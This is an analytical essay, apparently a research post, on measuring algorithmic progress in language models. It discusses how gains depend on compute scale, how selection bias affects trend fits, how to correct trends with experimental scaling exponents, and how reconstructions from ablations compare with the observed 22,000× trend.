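The gain nearly vanishes around 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules recommend similar models, so an experimenter who compared them only at that budget would conclude that the change was worthless. Kaplan's rule makes models too small below that budget and trains them on too little data above it. The formula for a pair of straight lines can't describe this pattern, because excess loss under Kaplan's rule is the sum of two terms that shrink at different rates. At very large budgets the data term dominates, and the gain grows roughly as C^0.51.

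The 1,309× already includes the 3.7×. The envelope picks the best model size for every budget, so the 2017-style Transformer in the worked example has a good split. With Kaplan's split, its gain over the LSTM would be about 350×, and the better split supplies the remaining 3.7×. This division mixes the two readings, because the 3.7× is calculated at the old rule's budget and the 1,309× at the new algorithm's. If the model with the best split has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule needs about 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP to match it. The better split then gives a gain of 7.1×, which leaves about 180× of the 1,309× for the move from the LSTM.

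The 3.7× was calculated, not measured, and both of its inputs are open to question. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the loss formula from partly reconstructed data, reports that the published constants fit those data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods also give somewhat different results. The formula puts the best model for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion they chose.

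Developers did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget of about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule gives roughly 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The loss formula implies a gain of about 11× over the rule at that budget, but only about 3× over the real GPT-3, which is within Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 1.75× to 4× for the change. A correction to a trend in published models should use the splits between parameters and tokens that developers chose, so the gain measured against the rule is probably too high at large budgets.

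### Choosing the reference algorithm

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm is the reference. Suppose nobody invents anything for three years and training compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The table applies the formula to the fixed pair of LSTM and 2017-style Transformer, and compares the result with that for an innovation whose gain is always 2×.

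| Year | Compute (FLOP) | 2017-style Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Gain of the constant innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 280× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 450× | 2× |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 720× | 2× |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 1,140× | 2× |

The algorithms stay the same over the three years in both columns. Even so, the Transformer appears to improve by about 1.6× a year (4.1 raised to the power 0.328) when measured against the LSTM, while the constant innovation shows no growth.

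The same sequence of models can therefore show rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts, trained with more compute each year. Their gain over an LSTM grows exponentially, but their gain over an ordinary modern Transformer stays at 2× if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. So a forecaster could be certain that gains over the LSTM will keep growing without having any reason to expect better algorithms than today's.

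The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, but it stops growing when compute does. An experimenter can separate this growth from the gain that came with the invention itself by estimating the gain at the compute developers were using when they adopted the new algorithm. The original base Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and the fitted gain over the LSTM at that budget is about 92×. At the 2023 budget it is about 1,400×, so growth in compute since 2017 accounts for a factor of about 15. To estimate how fast algorithms would improve at a fixed budget, the experimenter should compare each year's best algorithm with the previous year's at that budget. The Transformer's gain then counts only once, in the year it arrived.

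## Replacing the trend's scaling exponent with an experimental one

A researcher can also correct the observational trend directly with a scaling exponent from a controlled experiment. Ho and colleagues calculate their rate of progress by dividing by a fitted exponent, which can be replaced with the experimental one. This works only if the two exponents measure the same quantity, and in the best-known attempt they probably don't.

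### Estimating bias where two kinds of data overlap

The general method comes from medicine and the social sciences. Observational records in these fields cover many people, but the people themselves, their doctors or their schools chose the treatment. Experiments avoid this by assigning treatments at random, but they are often small or cover the wrong population. For example, a health organisation in California may have to rely on an old trial from Switzerland.

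Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, combine the two in three steps.

1. Estimate the treatment's effect on each kind of person from the observational data, ignoring any bias.
2. For the kinds of people in the experiment, compare this estimate with the experimental results. Fit a simple formula, such as a straight line, to the difference.
3. Use the formula to correct the observational estimate for everyone, including people unlike those in the experiment.

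The researcher therefore extrapolates only the bias, which may follow a simpler pattern than the effect itself. Kallus and colleagues prove that the method converges on the right answer under conditions that include the following: the bias follows the assumed formula, the observational data cover the experiment's population, and taking part in the experiment does not change the outcome. Outside the overlap, the researcher has no experimental results to check the formula against.

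Observational and experimental estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. An observational study and a trial of hormone therapy reached opposite results, and researchers have debated how much of the disagreement came from hidden differences between patients and how much from the age and health of the trial's participants. The same question arises when the two kinds of estimates disagree about AI models.

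Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025), in *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, estimate effects on outcomes that an experiment did not record. Their example is the effect of class size on high-school graduation. Ordinary regressions on school records gave an effect on test scores opposite in sign to the one in Tennessee's STAR experiment. Athey and colleagues used this discrepancy to measure selection, then controlled for it when they estimated the effect on graduation. They found that reducing class sizes by 25% raised graduation rates by 0.7 percentage points. The method assumes that the same hidden factors affect test scores and graduation.

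The correction can fail if the measure shared by both sources is too coarse. Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, considers pupils who have the same routine test score but differ in the ability that determined their class. A correction based on that score stays biased, so Kawato recommends that the experiment include both the same routine test and a more detailed assessment. For AI models, the equivalent would be to score the experimental models on the trend's own test texts and to record much more about each algorithm than its publication date.

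### How selection biases the trend

Whitfill drops the 2024 fit's assumption of equally good algorithms and adds a hidden term, ε, for how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the trend. To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill also assumes that models are effectively infinite in size and that irreducible loss is zero, so only data matter:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × Y − βε

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the date and B is a constant. The data exponent β measures how steeply loss falls with data, and β_year measures how much log loss falls each year at a fixed amount of data. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β.

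A researcher who can't observe ε has to fit the equation without it. Suppose developers with better algorithms also use more data. Models trained on more data then have lower losses partly because their algorithms are better, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. The fitted exponent is therefore too high, and the estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse.

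Whitfill's theorem generalizes this result, showing that the bias in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ln D and ε. It assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data lowers loss and that algorithms improve. It also limits how negative the correlation can be, which keeps the fitted exponent above zero.

Whitfill expects some correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size, because developers can test an algorithm in small experiments before they decide how much to spend on it, but its sign is unclear. The correlation is positive if the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets. It is negative if those developers stop at modest datasets because they already lead, though this argument is weaker if a leader also profits from extending its lead.

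To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated data using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. Whitfill set the true data exponent to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, about half the published rate. These percentages are logarithmic rates, so 45% means a gain of e^0.45, or 1.57×, a year. Whitfill then generated random values of ε with different correlations to dataset size, running 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

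| Correlation between data and hidden quality | Estimated rate | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.18× | 5× |
| True value | 45% | 1.57× | 90× |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5× | about 11,000× |

Moderate selection could therefore make a gain of 90× look like either 5× or 11,000×. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much algorithms differ between developers, which the simulation assumes.

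### The ninefold figure

The simulation shows only the effect that selection could have. For evidence of its actual effect, Whitfill compares two estimates of the data exponent, β. Fitting the trend gives about 0.04, while training one kind of model on different amounts of data in experiments gives about 0.37. Selection can't affect the experimental estimate because the algorithm stays the same. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 and keeping β_year the same divides the rate by about nine.

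Both exponents are uncertain. Whitfill cites Hoffmann and colleagues for the experimental exponent of 0.37, but their published value is 0.285. The higher value comes from *Chinchilla Scaling*, an attempt to replicate their formula that found 0.366. With 0.285, the overstatement would be about sevenfold. The 95% interval for the trend's exponent is 0.023 to 0.062, so even with 0.37 the overstatement could be from 6-fold to 16-fold.

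The factor of nine divides the logarithmic rate, not the total gain. A gain of 22,000× is e^10, and dividing the exponent by nine gives e^1.11, or about 3×. Equivalently, the halving time rises from 8.4 months to more than six years. Dividing 22,000 by nine would instead give about 2,400×, which corresponds to a fall of only 22% in the logarithmic rate.

Later summaries make this mistake easy. Gundlach and colleagues cite the total of 22,000× and then write that Whitfill's correction may reduce estimated progress "by about an order of magnitude", which a reader could take to mean about 2,200×. Anson Ho's newsletter post for Epoch AI says that growth rates might be as much as nine times slower. This is correct for logarithmic rates, but a reader could divide the percentage rate instead. Growth of 3× a year is 200% a year, and a ninth of that is 22%, while dividing the logarithm by nine gives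 13%.

A corrected total of 3× also seems too low. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9× gain at a very small scale, without counting gains from better data. The ninefold correction moves the trend's estimate from far above the experimental total to far below it.

### Refitting the time trend

The ninefold calculation corrects β but not β_year, although in Whitfill's model selection biases the estimates of both. When the correlation is negative, the fitted β is too low and the fitted β_year is too high. A consistent correction therefore requires refitting the time trend with the experimental exponent held fixed.

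Let g be the fitted logarithmic rate of progress, d the yearly growth in ln D, and r the fitted exponent divided by the experimental one. Calculating the corrected rate, g*, takes three steps.

1. According to the original fit, log loss falls each year by the fitted exponent times (g + d). Better algorithms contribute g and more data contributes d.
2. Selection doesn't change this total. By definition, ε is the part of algorithm quality that doesn't follow the time trend, so it can't make average losses fall faster or slower over time.
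3. With the experimental exponent, the same total must equal that exponent times (g* + d).

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for g* gives

**g\* = r(g + d) − d**

A researcher who has the underlying data can get the same result by adding β ln D to each model's log loss, with β taken from the experiments, and fitting a straight line to these sums against date alone. Dividing the line's yearly fall by β gives g*.

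For example, suppose a trend fit gives progress of 3× a year (g = ln 3, or 1.10) and a data exponent of 0.25, while experiments give an exponent of 0.37. Also suppose datasets grow about 2.5× a year (d = 0.9). The log of the loss then falls by 0.25 × (1.10 + 0.9), or 0.50, a year. With the experimental exponent, growth in data accounts for 0.37 × 0.9, or 0.33, of this fall. That leaves 0.17 for algorithms, and dividing by 0.37 gives g = 0.45, or progress of about 1.6× a year instead of 3×.

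The table repeats the calculation for other fitted exponents, and compares it with the simpler correction that only divides the rate.

| Fitted data exponent | Progress after dividing the rate only | Progress after refitting the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 3.0× a year | 3.0× a year |
| 0.30 | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| 0.25 | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 0.20 | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| 0.10 | 1.3× | 0.7× |
| 0.04 | 1.1× | 0.5× |

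The simpler correction is right only if datasets didn't grow (d = 0). Otherwise it is too small, because a steeper exponent also means data growth explains more of the improvement. The error increases with d. In the example with a fitted exponent of 0.25, raising d from 0.9 to 1.5 lowers the refitted rate from 1.6× to 1.3× a year.

In the bottom two rows, algorithms get worse. With a fitted exponent of 0.04, log loss falls by only 0.08 a year in total, whereas the experimental exponent implies growth in data alone should have lowered it by 0.33. The two are consistent only if algorithms became half as efficient each year.

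The published numbers lead to the same problem. In the 2024 fit, the yearly fall from better use of data is 0.036 and the data exponent is 0.040. With an experimental exponent of 0.37, progress is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. They grew far faster. Many of the early models were trained on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million words, while Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2021.

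Selection would also have to be extremely strong to turn a true exponent of 0.37 into 0.04. Whitfill's formula implies that a developer with ten times the usual amount of data for its date would, on average, have to use algorithms nearly eight times less data-efficient, which would cancel almost all the benefit of the extra data. Even in the simulation with a correlation of −0.5, the fitted exponent should be at least 0.18. It is more likely that 0.04 and 0.37 measure different things.

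### Why the two exponents may not be comparable

The largest problem is probably irreducible loss. The 2024 fit sets it to zero, so its exponents describe how steeply the total loss falls. The experimental exponent describes only the excess loss, which is the part above the irreducible loss. If most of the loss is irreducible, the total falls slowly even when the excess falls steeply.

The scaling exponent for the whole loss can be much smaller than the exponent for the part that comes from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula predicts a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Only 0.48 of that loss comes from limited data. As training data increases, that part falls with an exponent of 0.285, but the whole loss falls with an exponent of only about 0.054. For Chinchilla, the exponent for the whole loss is about 0.021.

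The 0.040 in the trend fit also applies to only part of the loss, because the fit has a separate term for model size. The data term makes up roughly half of the predicted loss, so the whole loss falls with an exponent of about 0.02. On this basis, the experimental exponent is one to three times the trend's for these two models, rather than nine times.

A trend without any selection bias can therefore appear to need a large correction. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 2.0 is irreducible, so excess loss is a fifth of the total. Suppose also that the true data exponent is 0.37 and that algorithms improve at a logarithmic rate of 1.0, or 2.7× a year. A fit that ignores irreducible loss will give an exponent of about 0.074, a fifth of the true one. It will also give a fall in log loss of 0.074 a year at fixed data, a fifth of the true figure for excess loss. The two errors cancel, so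 the fit gives the correct rate of 1.0. A researcher who then replaces only the exponent gets 0.074/0.37, or 0.2, and wrongly concludes that progress was overstated fivefold. Refitting the whole trend with 0.37 is even less accurate, giving a rate of about −0.5 if d is again 0.9.

Ho and colleagues doubt that irreducible loss explains their low exponents, because the exponents stayed the same when they added it to the model. But their fit put the irreducible loss for WikiText-103 at almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval that reached only 0.25, so the model was practically unchanged. Experiments on web text give values between about 1.7 and 2.0. The value for WikiText-103 may be different, but it can't plausibly be zero, so the check doesn't show what the exponents would be with a realistic irreducible loss.

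They attribute the low exponent to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Across most of that range, the curves published by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so it is hard to tell a low exponent from a high one using these data. Kaplan and colleagues, who also left out irreducible loss, published a curve with an exponent of 0.048 for compute. They trained their models in controlled experiments, so a low exponent can occur without selection.

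The two sources also count data differently. The trend fit uses the size of the training set, while Hoffmann and colleagues count the tokens a model processes in training. Many early models were trained with repeated passes over a small dataset. In a version of the trend fit that counts repeated tokens, the data exponent falls to 0.024 and the parameter exponent doubles to 0.135. Whitfill's calculation would give an overstatement of about 15-fold if applied to that version.

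The content of the training data changed as well. Developers trained many of the early models only on the benchmark's own training text, and later ones on much larger collections from the web. Those collections are less like the Wikipedia articles in the test, so each token probably helps less. In one experiment cited by Ho and colleagues, changing the mix to include Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount, lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a fall in loss of 0.39, or roughly four years of algorithmic progress at the trend's rate of about 10% lower perplexity a year. A trend fit that includes only the number of tokens can therefore underestimate the effect of more data if the data also becomes less relevant to the test.

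Even controlled experiments give different compute exponents, such as 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues. A third group, using the same tokenizer as Gundlach and colleagues and slightly different data, found 0.092 to 0.106. A researcher who tried to remove a bias using an exponent from the wrong experiment could introduce an error of more than 60%.

Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as the result of a first-pass argument and says that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Anson Ho has nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". That description is fair for the theorem, which shows that the trend could be badly wrong in either direction. The ninefold figure is much less well supported, and a forecaster shouldn't use it as a correction.

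### When the correction is usable

Replacing the exponent is reasonable under four conditions.

1. **The measurements match.** The researcher should test the experimental models on the same text as the published ones, with the same tokenizer, and count training data in the same way. Both fits should also use the same irreducible loss.
2. The experiments cover at least part of the range of compute in the trend, and the exponent is stable across that part. An experiment that is entirely below the range has no overlap in which to measure the bias.
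3. The published models share one exponent. This is doubtful for a trend that includes both LSTMs and Transformers, which had different exponents in the small experiments. A researcher could use a separate exponent for each architecture, or restrict the trend to Transformers.
4. **The result survives reasonable changes.** The researcher should repeat the calculation across the uncertainty in both exponents, in the growth of data and in the irreducible loss. If plausible inputs make progress negative, the two sources are probably not comparable.

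A trend fitted only to recent Transformers, with their losses remeasured on the same text, might meet these conditions. The researcher would subtract the irreducible loss, fix the exponents for both parameters and data at their experimental values, and estimate only the constants and the time trend. If only the data exponent were fixed, the same selection effect could still bias the parameter exponent.

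### Finding changes in compute that have nothing to do with algorithms

Whitfill also suggests correcting the exponent without small experiments, by using what economists call an instrument. An instrument changes one variable without directly affecting the outcome or the hidden factors behind it. Here, it would change how much compute developers use but not how good their algorithms are.

Suppose a public supercomputer centre held a lottery for extra training time. Winners end up using four times as much compute as losers, and their models have 12% less excess loss. The compute exponent is then −ln(0.88)/ln(4), or 0.092. Chance decided who got more compute, so selection can't explain the difference. Unlike a small experiment, the lottery measures the exponent for the models developers build, at the scale they build them. A researcher could then fix the exponent at this value and refit the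 time trend.

Most real events make worse instruments. A shortage of chips reduces compute, but it may also push developers to find more efficient algorithms. Developers with less compute would then have better algorithms, which would make the estimated exponent too low and progress look too fast. A useful instrument also has to create differences in compute between developers at the same date. A gradual fall in chip prices affects everyone at once, so a researcher can't separate its effect from the passage of time.

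Even if a supercomputer centre allocated compute time by lottery, winners might spend some of their extra time on research and improve their algorithms. The estimated exponent would then be too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes an experiment that would show how serious this problem is. Researchers would receive randomly chosen compute budgets, and the experiment would measure how much each group improved its algorithms. If larger budgets led to much better algorithms, the centre would have to require every winner to keep its existing recipe, which would make the lottery an ordinary scaling experiment.

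## Rebuilding the trend from measured gains

A researcher can also build a total from measured gains alone and compare it with the observational trend, instead of replacing the trend's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues do this for 2023 and get about 3,360×, compared with 22,000× from the trend. Their total is this large because they evaluate the gains at the compute that notable models used. At the small scale of their experiments, it was less than 100×.

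### Placing each gain at the compute of its year

The method has four steps.

1. Fit a line to the training compute of notable models. Gundlach and colleagues use Epoch AI's data, in which compute grows about 4.1× a year and reaches 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. The same line gives 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP for 2017, close to what the original base Transformer took.
2. Evaluate each gain at the line's value for the chosen year. The 2017-style Transformer's gain over the LSTM is roughly 80× at the compute of 2017, 330× at that of 2020 and 1,309× at that of 2023.
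3. Multiply the gains, and reduce the product where experiments show that innovations overlap.
4. Compare the result with the trend over the same number of years. Whatever the measured gains don't explain is the residual.

For 2023, the calculation is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360 using the unrounded factors. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's split between parameters and data gives 352×, rebalancing that split gives 3.7×, and the scale-invariant changes give 2.6×. The 2.6× is consistent with 2× for mixture-of-experts and about 1.3× for the changes to the Transformer since 2017.

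Multiplying the separately measured gains from those later changes gives 3.55×, but the complete recipes differed by only 1.33×, so Gundlach and colleagues scale the product down to match. Without this allowance for interactions, the total would be about 9,200× and the residual only 2.4×. They measured the overlap in tiny models, and only among changes to the Transformer. The calculation assumes that mixture-of-experts, the better split and the move from the LSTM don't overlap with one another.

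Because gains multiply, the natural way to divide up the total is by logarithms.

| Source of progress | Gain | Share of the trend's 22,000×, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352× | 59% |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7× | 13% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 19% |

The measured gains therefore account for about 81% of the trend. That percentage can be misleadingly high, since 3,360 is only 15% of 22,000.

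### Using the same number of years

Gundlach and colleagues describe both totals as progress from 2012 to 2023, but the trend's 22,000× fits the ten years from 2014 to 2023. Over the full eleven years, the trend implies roughly 93,000×. The residual would then be about 28×, and the measured gains would explain 71% of the trend instead of 81%.

The original comparison still works if both totals cover ten years. All the gains in the reconstruction date from 2017 or later, so starting in 2014 instead of 2012 removes none of them. The reconstruction starts from a generic LSTM that developers could have built in 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that later variants hardly improved on it. A gain of 3,360× over ten years is about 2.3× a year, compared with 2.7× for the trend.

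The reconstructed total is equivalent to a halving time of 10.2 months. This is well within the trend's original interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the residual could be entirely statistical error.

### What could explain the remaining 6.5×

Better data could explain the residual, because the trend includes data improvements that the reconstruction omits. A gain of 3×, the figure used in the small-scale total, would reduce the residual to 2.2×. Patel and Han report a gain of 12.0× in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which would more than eliminate it. But their figure comes from benchmark questions, while the trend is based on loss on old text collections. Filtering web pages for educational content could improve a model's answers without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles.

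The gain from data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, whereas large models can also learn from poorer text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Data could plausibly account for half of the residual or almost none of it.

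Better tokenizers might add some gain, but the 1.6× in the small-scale total comes from using English tokenizers on other languages. Combining that 1.6× with 3× for data would leave a residual of only about 1.4×.

Innovations left out of the experiments could also fill the gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that mixture-of-experts might be worth 3× and tricks missing from the ablations another 2×. Multiplying these by up to 1.5× for the changes that Gundlach and colleagues did consider gives about 9×, rather than their 2.6×. The post puts all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its correct tuning, at less than 10×. It puts methods that make long texts practical in a separate category, which it considers important but hard to quantify. The experiments used sequences of 128 tokens, so they couldn't measure the effect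 of these methods either.

A higher value for mixture-of-experts could close the gap by itself. Forethought cites estimates of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total to about 11,800×, and using 20× would put it above the trend. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better methods for using many experts came after the period they study. A reconstruction should count only the designs that notable models used at the time, so 2× is the safer choice for 2023 but probably too low for later years.

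Errors in the existing factors could make the true residual larger. The 352× relies on extending an LSTM's scaling curve far beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. Partway along that extension, at around 10^19 FLOP, the fitted curves give a gain of about 125× from the move to Transformers. As a rough check, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20× to 50× at that scale. If that lower range were right and the gain grew with compute at the fitted rate, the total for 2023 would be between about 540× and 1,340×, and the residual between 16× and 41×.

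Finally, the trend itself may be wrong. Selection bias could have made it too high or too low, and the 22,000× target may be far from the real figure.

### Is the fit too good?

The close match has made some readers more suspicious. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the measured gains seem to account for nearly the whole trend, even though the experiments omit long-context methods and other real improvements. Those omissions should have left a larger gap, so the post infers that some of the included gains are too big.

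The numbers support this objection. Multiplying 3× for data, 1.6× for tokenizers and the extra 3.5× that the post's guesses imply for missed innovations gives about 17×, but the gap between the reconstruction and the trend is only 6.5×. At least one of those three factors, the reconstruction or the trend must be wrong, and probably several are. The post responded to an earlier reconstructed total of 6,930×, which left an even smaller gap. Revised fits have since halved that total without changing the list of innovations.

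A small residual is therefore weak evidence for the method. Suppose the true total was 1,000× and the LSTM curve overstated the Transformer's gain about threefold. The reconstruction would still come to roughly 3,360×, and it would appear to agree with 22,000× only because both figures were too high. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho doubts that the two numbers can be compared cleanly, because existing trend estimates ignore scale dependence. Ho treats the experiments as a plausible explanation of rapid measured progress, not as confirmation of a particular rate.

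The evidence for scale dependence is that the LSTM and Transformer curves have different slopes. This difference would remain even if the total measured gain had missed the trend by a factor of ten.

### Separating new algorithms from growing compute

Repeating the reconstruction with a fixed compute budget shows how much of the progress depended on more compute. At 10^18 FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2016, the first version of the experimental study implies a total gain of 155×, and the latest published curves give about the same. Gundlach and colleagues also wrote in the first version that progress at 10^18 FLOP was only 20×, but the latest version gives that figure for 10^16 FLOP, which fits the curves better.

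The yearly rate depends on the period over which the gain is spread. Gundlach takes the 155× to cover 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58× a year, with efficiency doubling every 18 months. Forethought dates it to 2017–2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months, compared with about 7 months along the compute frontier. The longer period is more appropriate because the total is measured from an LSTM available in 2012. But neither rate describes a steady process, because most of the gain came from one change.

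| | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Move from the LSTM to the Transformer | About 54× | 352× |
| All later changes | 2.85× | About 9.5× |
| Total | 155× | 3,360× |

At the smaller budget, the Transformer accounts for about four-fifths of the progress on a log scale. The later changes, which Gundlach's calculation places between 2019 and 2023, amount to 1.3× a year, or a doubling every 32 months. A forecaster who expects 1.58× a year to continue at a fixed small budget therefore assumes that researchers will regularly find something as important as the Transformer.

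The remaining factor of about 22 in the 3,360× comes from applying the same algorithms at 2023's compute instead of 10^18 FLOP. Averaged over eleven years, new algorithms at fixed compute contribute about 1.6× a year and the growth of their gains with compute contributes about 1.3×, for a combined 2.1×. A lower fixed budget shifts more of the total to compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the fixed-compute gain is only about 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts.

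The estimate also depends on which algorithm gets the fixed budget. An LSTM would need 155× the compute to match a modern model trained with 10^18 FLOP. If the LSTM gets the 10^18 FLOP instead, the published curves imply that a modern model could match it with about 1/60 of that compute. This lowers the rate over eleven years from 1.58× to about 1.45× per year.

This split covers only the innovations in the reconstruction. Anson Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before the post even though training compute grew little. Gains that depend on growing compute can't easily explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

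### Why similar rates are weak evidence

Several experiments at small scale give rates close to 1.6× a year.

| Experiment | Years | Includes the move to Transformers | Includes better data | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations and scaling curves, at 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Yes | No | 1.58× |
| The same, later changes only | 2019–2023 | No | No | 1.30× |
| Retrained recipes, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | No | No | 1.24× |
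| Retrained recipes and data, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | No | Yes | 1.57× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | No | No | 1.6×–1.7× |

The three highest rates come mostly from different sources. The Transformer accounts for most of the 1.58×, but all the models in the other two experiments were already Transformers. Better data accounts for most of the 1.57×, but speedrun contestants all had to use the same data. For recipe changes since 2019, which all three experiments measure, the rates are 1.24×, 1.30× and at least 1.6× a year. Over six years these compound to 3.6×, 4.8× and at least 17×, so the estimates differ by more than a factor of four.

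The speedrun rate also depends on treating the competition as a record of progress since 2019. METR (2026) counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut training time 31-fold. METR classified the records by the origin of their main idea, with help from an AI coding assistant. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by 6.7×, ideas they adapted by 3.0×, and ideas they invented by 1.6×.

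This supports spreading most of the gain over a longer period, although some of the imports were new in 2024. For example, one record made training 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. The invented ideas alone amount to a gain of about 1.3× a year over the 22 months of records. Some of them matter beyond the competition, including the Muon optimiser, which a contestant introduced in the third record and developers have used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

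Measuring training time instead of operations gives yet another rate. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2, or about 2.6× a year. This is very close to the trend's 2.7×, but the agreement is a coincidence. The estimate includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips, neither of which reduces the number of operations.

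Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from data. The 5× from learning algorithms would be only 1.3× a year. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show that slow algorithmic progress is compatible with a very large fall in cost, but they don't measure the rate of that progress.

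All the small experiments leave out things that the trend may include. Patel and Han list improvements that matter mainly for larger models or longer texts. Most of the text collections they compare are drawn from the same web scrape, so the comparison gives little evidence about newly collected text, writing by paid experts or AI-generated text. These omissions suggest that 1.6× is too low for overall progress, but they don't show by how much.

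### An earlier adjustment for fixed hardware

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a cruder version of the same correction in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They wanted to know how fast software could improve if AI systems did the research but the supply of chips stayed the same. Historical rates might overstate that speed, because researchers kept getting more hardware, and each increase may have let them find easy improvements that only work at the new scale.

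To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compared Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling time for efficiency in image recognition with the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found at AlexNet's fixed level of accuracy. They therefore multiplied their estimate of the returns to software research by 9/16, which lowered it from about 3 to 1.7. These returns are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

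Applying the same ratio to language models would lengthen the trend's halving time from 8.4 to about 15 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.75× a year. Over ten years, the total gain would fall from about 20,000× to 260×, a 44% reduction on a log scale. The experimental reconstruction gives a similar log-scale reduction of 38% if a researcher moves from 2023's compute to a fixed 10^18 FLOP.

The reasoning is sound, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. The two image-recognition studies differ in their methods and in the models they include, so hardware scale may explain only part of the difference between 9 and 16 months. The interval around Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate runs from 4 to 25 months, so the data don't clearly show any difference. Also, as algorithms improve, models need less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy, so measuring progress at a fixed accuracy shifts the measurement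 towards smaller scales. If gains grow with scale, this will give a lower rate than measuring at the original compute budget.

### Stating a corrected range

An estimate is more useful if it gives a separate range for each quantity, along with its dates, its compute budget and the methods that produced its low and high ends. A single corrected number would hide the most important disagreements.

| Quantity | Central estimates per year | Basis for the low end | Basis for the high end |
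|---|---|---|---|
| Progress along the compute frontier, 2014–2023 | 1.9×–2.7× | Reconstruction with the lowest outside estimate for the Transformer | Original trend fit |
| Progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 1.45×–1.6× | Fixed budget given to the LSTM | Fixed budget given to the modern model |
| Recipes only, at small scale, since 2019 | 1.2×–1.7× | Retrained recipes | Speedrun |
| Recipes and data, at small scale, since 2019 | 1.6×–2.3× | Recipes and data retrained together | Speedrun gain multiplied by 10× for data |

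These ranges show how far the methods disagree, and they aren't confidence intervals. The first row is best read alongside the trend's updated interval, 1.5× to 64× a year. The narrow range in the second row is especially easy to misread, because both ends come from the same LSTM curve and would move together if that curve were wrong. The top of the last row, 10×, is also on the high side, because part of it reflects a better balance between model size and data.

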